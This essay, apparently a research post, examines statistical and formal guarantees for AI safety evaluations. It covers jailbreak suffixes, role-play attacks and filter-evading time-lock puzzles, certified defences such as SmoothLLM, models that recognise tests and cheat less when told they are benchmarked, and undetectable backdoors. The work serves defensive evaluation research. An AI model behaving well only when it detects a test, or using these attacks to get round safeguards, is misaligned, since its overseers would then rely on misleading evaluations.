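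A single failure rate also gives every failure the same weight. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that an agent's failures range from a result in the wrong format to a deleted database. It recommends that evaluators report worst-case outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. A separate bound for each level of severity would help, but bounding the most severe level requires the largest sample.

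Finally, a developer can choose an easy distribution of inputs. If 90% of the requests in a test are harmless, 300 trials will include only about 30 harmful ones. The failure rate on harmful requests could then be nearly 10% even if a 1% bound over all requests is valid.

### What a shared distribution would repair

If every developer used the same distribution, judge and sampling rule, none could lower its reported failure rate by adding harmless requests or choosing the type of conversation that suited its model. The bounds would also be comparable, given enough samples. A tester needs about 3,800 independent conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 2% and 3%. Wang and colleagues used only 50 for each specification.

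Each test can also use new inputs drawn from a shared distribution, which has the same benefits and limits as rotating a benchmark's questions.

Sharing a specification wouldn't make its input distribution realistic or its judge accurate. If the distribution left out a common kind of attack, every developer's certificate would have the same gap, and developers would have less reason to look for it. A realistic distribution would probably need developers' data, because they have the best records of what people actually ask.

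A buyer wouldn't have to wait for a perfect specification. It could require a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, on new conversations generated by a named program and scored by a named judge. The simplest test requires no failures in 3,000 conversations, but a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail it about 26% of the time. Allowing up to two failures in about 6,300 conversations gives the same guarantee and reduces that model's chance of failing to about 3%. Such a contract would give developers a reason to adopt a shared specification.

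## What could be proved against an adversary that adapts

A bound on failures over conversations from a named program reveals little about an attacker who writes different ones. *To Be or to Game* therefore sets a harder target:

Pr(adversary fools the evaluation) ≤ ε

A soundness bound is a proved upper limit on the chance that an adversary passes an evaluation it should fail. The probability comes only from random choices that the tester or a safeguard makes, such as which question to ask next. The bound has to hold even if the adversary reads the specification and chooses its best strategy.

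Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a test that fails every system has ε = 0. A useful test also needs completeness, meaning a good system has a high chance of passing.

### Who the adversary is

The formula does not define the adversary. It could be an outsider attacking the system, a developer that wants to pass the evaluation, or the model itself, and each requires a different proof.

| Adversary | What it controls | How it fools the evaluation | What the specification must fix first |
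|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Its prompts | The system passes, but the attacker still gets harmful help from it | The changes it may make to a prompt, its number of attempts, what it knows about the safeguards, and the judge |
| Developer | Training, the weights and the choice of model to submit | A system that doesn't meet the claim passes | The claim as a property of the model, the tester's access, the number of submissions, and a way to check that customers get the tested model |
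| Model | Its own answers and actions | It behaves well in the test and worse in use | What counts as use, which differences between test and use the model can observe, and what it remembers between tests |

Researchers have made the most progress on the outside attacker, because they can describe some attacks exactly.

### The SmoothLLM certificate

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a safeguard, with a proof, against attacks that add a string of odd-looking characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. A program finds the suffix by trial and error, typically with about 256,000 queries. The researchers found that these suffixes often stop working when someone changes a few characters.

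SmoothLLM makes N copies of each prompt and replaces some of the characters in each copy at random. The model answers all the copies, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the user gets an answer that matches the majority verdict.

Suppose each altered copy resists the attack with probability α, independently of the others. The attack fails if at least half the copies resist, which has probability

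Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With α = 0.8 and N = 11, the probability that a majority (at least six copies) resists is about 0.99. The vote helps only if α is above one half. With α = 0.4, a single copy resists 40% of the time, but a majority of 11 copies resists only about 25% of the time.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k characters of the suffix change and works otherwise. The average attack on Llama 2 in their tests was 168 characters long, including a 95-character suffix. If SmoothLLM replaces 10% of the characters, it changes 16 per copy, about nine of them in the suffix. For k = 8, α is about 0.78, and SmoothLLM with 11 copies resists the attack about 98% of the time. For k = 17, α is zero, because SmoothLLM replaces only 16 characters per copy.

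In experiments, the SmoothLLM safeguard cut the success rate of one suffix attack from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models, to below 1% on both. A version of the attack adapted to SmoothLLM did no better. The safeguard also made the models less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters replaced, Llama 2's score on a common-sense reasoning test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

The guarantee covers one attempt. At α = 0.8 and N = 11, an attack has about a 1.2% chance of getting through. Because SmoothLLM draws new random characters each time, an attacker who sent the same prompt 100 times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. A bound that covers a persistent attacker has to include the number of attempts.

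The certificate also applies to a safeguard rather than a test. It could support an evaluation's conclusion that a system resists certain attacks, but only if the developer keeps the same safeguard and settings after release.

### A weaker assumption and an attack outside it

Real attacks don't stop working at an exact number of changed characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that the success rate decays gradually. In one case, it was roughly

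0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

after k changes. The curve levels off at 1.3%, so no value of k makes the original assumption strictly true.

They replace it with a weaker one, under which an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes to its suffix. (This ε differs from the one in the soundness bound.) For ε = 0.05, the curve gives k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 replaced characters, they suggest ten copies to reach a 95% chance of resisting. This is cautious, since by their formula three copies would resist about 98% of the time.

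The new certificate is more realistic but less like a theorem about an adversary. Its ε comes from measuring particular attacks on two particular 7-billion-parameter models, and the certificate assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. If an attacker searched for a suffix that survives random edits, the measured ε would no longer apply.

An attacker can also avoid suffixes by wrapping a harmful request in a role-play story. This attack relies on the story's meaning, which survives a few spelling mistakes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six safeguards on six open models, using attacks that included 100 prompts of this kind, mostly from public sources. SmoothLLM's assumption predicts that α will be close to zero for such prompts and that the vote will add nothing.

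The results fit that prediction. SmoothLLM didn't lower the average attack success rate, even though the attackers hadn't adapted their prompts to it. The rate was 13.33% without a safeguard and 15.17% with SmoothLLM, a difference small enough to be chance. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the altered characters weakened the model's refusals. They may be right, but they compared 30 combinations of model and safeguard without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two differences of this size could arise by chance. The evidence that SmoothLLM didn't help is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

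*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes rewriting the prompt, such as by paraphrasing or summarising it, instead of altering characters. This should work better against strange suffixes, but a harmful story remains harmful when paraphrased faithfully. In the audit, the average success rate with this method was 16%.

Erase-and-Check, another safeguard in the audit, has a guarantee that doesn't depend on fragility. It deletes words or word fragments from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit d, and runs a filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added a suffix of at most d fragments to a harmful request, one of those versions is the original request. The safeguard therefore catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests with no suffix, whatever the added suffix says. This worst-case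 bound covers only added suffixes. On the audit's prompts, the attack success rate was 13.16% whether the safeguard deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the text.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a prompt filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can't catch every harmful prompt. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter can't. The result assumes that such puzzles exist, and it doesn't rule out filters that check the model's answers or use its internal workings.

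### Why repetition works in an interactive proof

The idea of soundness comes from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The proof is sound if even the cleverest prover has only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement.

In a common classroom example, the prover claims that two balls have different colours, and the verifier is colour-blind. The verifier shows the prover the balls, hides them, and flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time. Over 20 rounds, a dishonest prover's chance of getting every answer right falls to (1/2)²⁰, or about one in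 a million.

Repetition works here because the balls stay the same from round to round and a dishonest prover cannot tell whether the verifier has swapped them. An AI model's behaviour, by contrast, depends on its input, and the model may be able to distinguish a test from real use.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise. If it fails to recognise one test in five, at random, it has only about a 1% chance of passing 20 tests, so running many tests is likely to catch it. But if all the tests share a telltale sign, such as a fictional company that the model knows doesn't exist, it will recognise every test and pass however many it is given. A cautious model, which behaves badly only when it has strong evidence that the situation is real, is just as hard to catch.

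A simple inequality shows how much a test can prove in this case. For any pattern that a model can observe, compare how often it appears in tests and in use, and let δ be the largest difference. Then

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in tests + δ

If a model labels 80% of tests and 20% of real tasks as tests, δ is at least 0.6. After 3,000 random trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate in tests is below 0.1%. But the inequality's upper bound on the failure rate in use is still at least about 60%. More trials reduce the 0.1% but not δ, which falls only if the tester makes the tests look more like real use.

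This is a worst case, and a model that behaves the same way everywhere has no gap. But its test results may look identical to those of a model that hides its failures.

### What recent models recognise

Frontier models now often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

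A model may also suspect it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes the institute's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. These figures don't give δ because they don't include how often the model mistakes real use for a test, and a model that called everything a test would correctly identify 100% of evaluations.

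Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked inside the model for signs that it was aware of being tested. In 43% of transcripts, the audit linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

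A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test environment that invited cheating, run with and without a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers only one environment, and the author calls the work very tentative.

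OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. Some of the models may therefore have failed because they misunderstood the test's purpose.

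OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between how its models behave in tests and in real use. This is a good way to check whether a test is realistic, but it counts only the failures that OpenAI notices. A model that hid its bad behaviour well would seem to have no gap.

### The precedent of defeat devices

Carmakers have already cheated on a standard test by building cars that recognise it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect a laboratory emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

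The laboratory measurements were accurate, and repeating them would have given the same reassuring result. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment attached. The EU added on-road tests to its approval rules from 2017, which reduced δ in the inequality.

Volkswagen's software could easily recognize the official emissions test because the test followed a published pattern of speeds. A shared AI test could have the same weakness unless each round uses new tasks based on real work. With users' permission, an AI company could replay real tasks in a copy of the system where a failure does no harm.

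The comparison with cars has a limit. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device on purpose, so investigators could look for code and emails, and US law already banned such devices. An AI model might learn to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it, and its developer might not know.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest developer could build a model that passes even tests that look exactly like real use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, then sells customers a service that changes a few minor details of their applications so that the bank approves their loans.

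In the most general construction, the company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the key-holder wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. To find an input where the two classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. At a typical security level, a tester who had guessed a million times a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a quadrillion of succeeding.

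This proof limits every test that uses only inputs and outputs. If a test passes 99% of honest models, it must also pass about 99% of backdoored ones, because a noticeably lower rate would help tell the two apart, which the proof rules out. If the claim is that no input triggers the forbidden behaviour, ε can't be much below 0.99.

The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure and that the tester has limited computing power and can't see inside the model. It matters only for some claims. For example, a backdoor that needs a secret key doesn't disprove a developer's claim that a model fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. The precise claim in a specification therefore also determines whether a proof is possible.

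### What access to weights and training records could change

A tester who has the weights could look for the part of the model that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that no efficient tester can detect, even with the weights and the training data. To plant one, the developer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model and assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. The same method may not work on a large language model, but the result shows that access to the weights doesn't guarantee that a tester will find a backdoor.

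Other backdoors are easier to reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who plants a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples. If the training procedure can learn the secret rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

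This helps a developer worried about tampered data, although the defender still has to find examples that trigger the backdoor. It helps much less against a dishonest developer, who can choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly, because Kaneko's proof doesn't cover either method.

Training records could rule out some of this tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove to a verifier that it had run an agreed training procedure correctly. The verifier could supply the random numbers used in training, or several independent parties could generate them together. This would be an interactive proof in the original sense, with a proven limit on the chance that cheating goes undetected.

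Such a proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself. It would also require everyone to agree on the procedure in advance, but frontier developers compete on their training methods and keep them secret. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer followed the procedure, and the resulting model could still be dangerous or behave differently in tests.

It is easier to prove that a developer sells the same model it submitted for testing. The tester can record a hash of the weights, and nobody knows a practical way to produce different weights with the same hash. Because most customers use models on a company's servers, an inspector or secure hardware would also have to confirm which weights those servers run. These checks don't prove that the model is safe, but without them the test results may not describe the product.

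### Whether one theorem would become a floor

*To Be or to Game* predicts that later papers will have to match the first soundness theorem. SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check have offered guarantees of roughly the right form since 2023, but they are an imperfect test of this prediction because they are safeguards rather than evaluations.

Some researchers did respond as predicted. Kumarappan and Mehrotra set out to repair the SmoothLLM certificate, and Pratap and colleagues checked its assumptions. But the paper on semantic smoothing, which appeared a few months after SmoothLLM, makes no formal claim. Of the six safeguards in the 2026 audit, three have no formal guarantee against jailbreaks. A formal guarantee hasn't become a minimum standard even among papers on the same kind of safeguard. Developers have even less reason to offer a comparable one, and the EU's Code of Practice mentions quantitative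 safety guarantees only as an example of a possible safeguard.

Even in cryptography, which the post takes as its model, companies were slow to adopt such results. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, with a proof of its security. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages prepared with an older method by sending a server about a million altered versions. That year, the main RSA standard recommended OAEP for new applications, but the protocol that secures web traffic didn't drop the older method until 2018. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in OAEP's proof, which other cryptographers then closed for RSA.

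Standards writers and software companies had strong reasons to adopt OAEP. It added almost no computation, it protected against an attack that criminals could use, and it left little room for argument about what counted as a break. Governments also created demand for approved encryption through rules such as FIPS 140.

In image classification, by contrast, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how to certify robustness, which means proving that small changes to an image can't alter a classifier's answer. Their method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. It later inspired SmoothLLM. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, their classifier was provably correct on 49% of images against any change up to a certain size, equivalent to shifting one colour value in one pixel by half its range.

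Researchers took up the method and competed to improve the percentages, but companies seem to have made little use of it, and no major buyer required a certificate. Robey and colleagues note that such methods need hundreds or thousands of queries for each image. The guarantee also covers only tiny changes to pixels, while a real attacker could put a sticker on a road sign or use a different picture.

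An AI safety theorem today would resemble the image certificates more than OAEP. It would probably cover a narrow kind of attack, add to the cost of each answer, and depend on a fallible judge. Researchers would cite it and try to improve it, which is worthwhile, but developers would have little reason to adopt it unless a buyer or regulator asked for it.

The more useful lesson from cryptography may be to define attacks precisely. When NIST asked for new quantum-resistant encryption methods in 2016, it stated exactly what an attacker could do and what would count as a successful attack, so everyone could attack the candidates under the same rules. It said it would consider security proofs but didn't require them. An AI buyer could likewise specify the attacker's access, the number of attempts and who or what judges whether an attack succeeded. The buyer could then require developers' systems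 to withstand that attacker long before anyone proves that they will.
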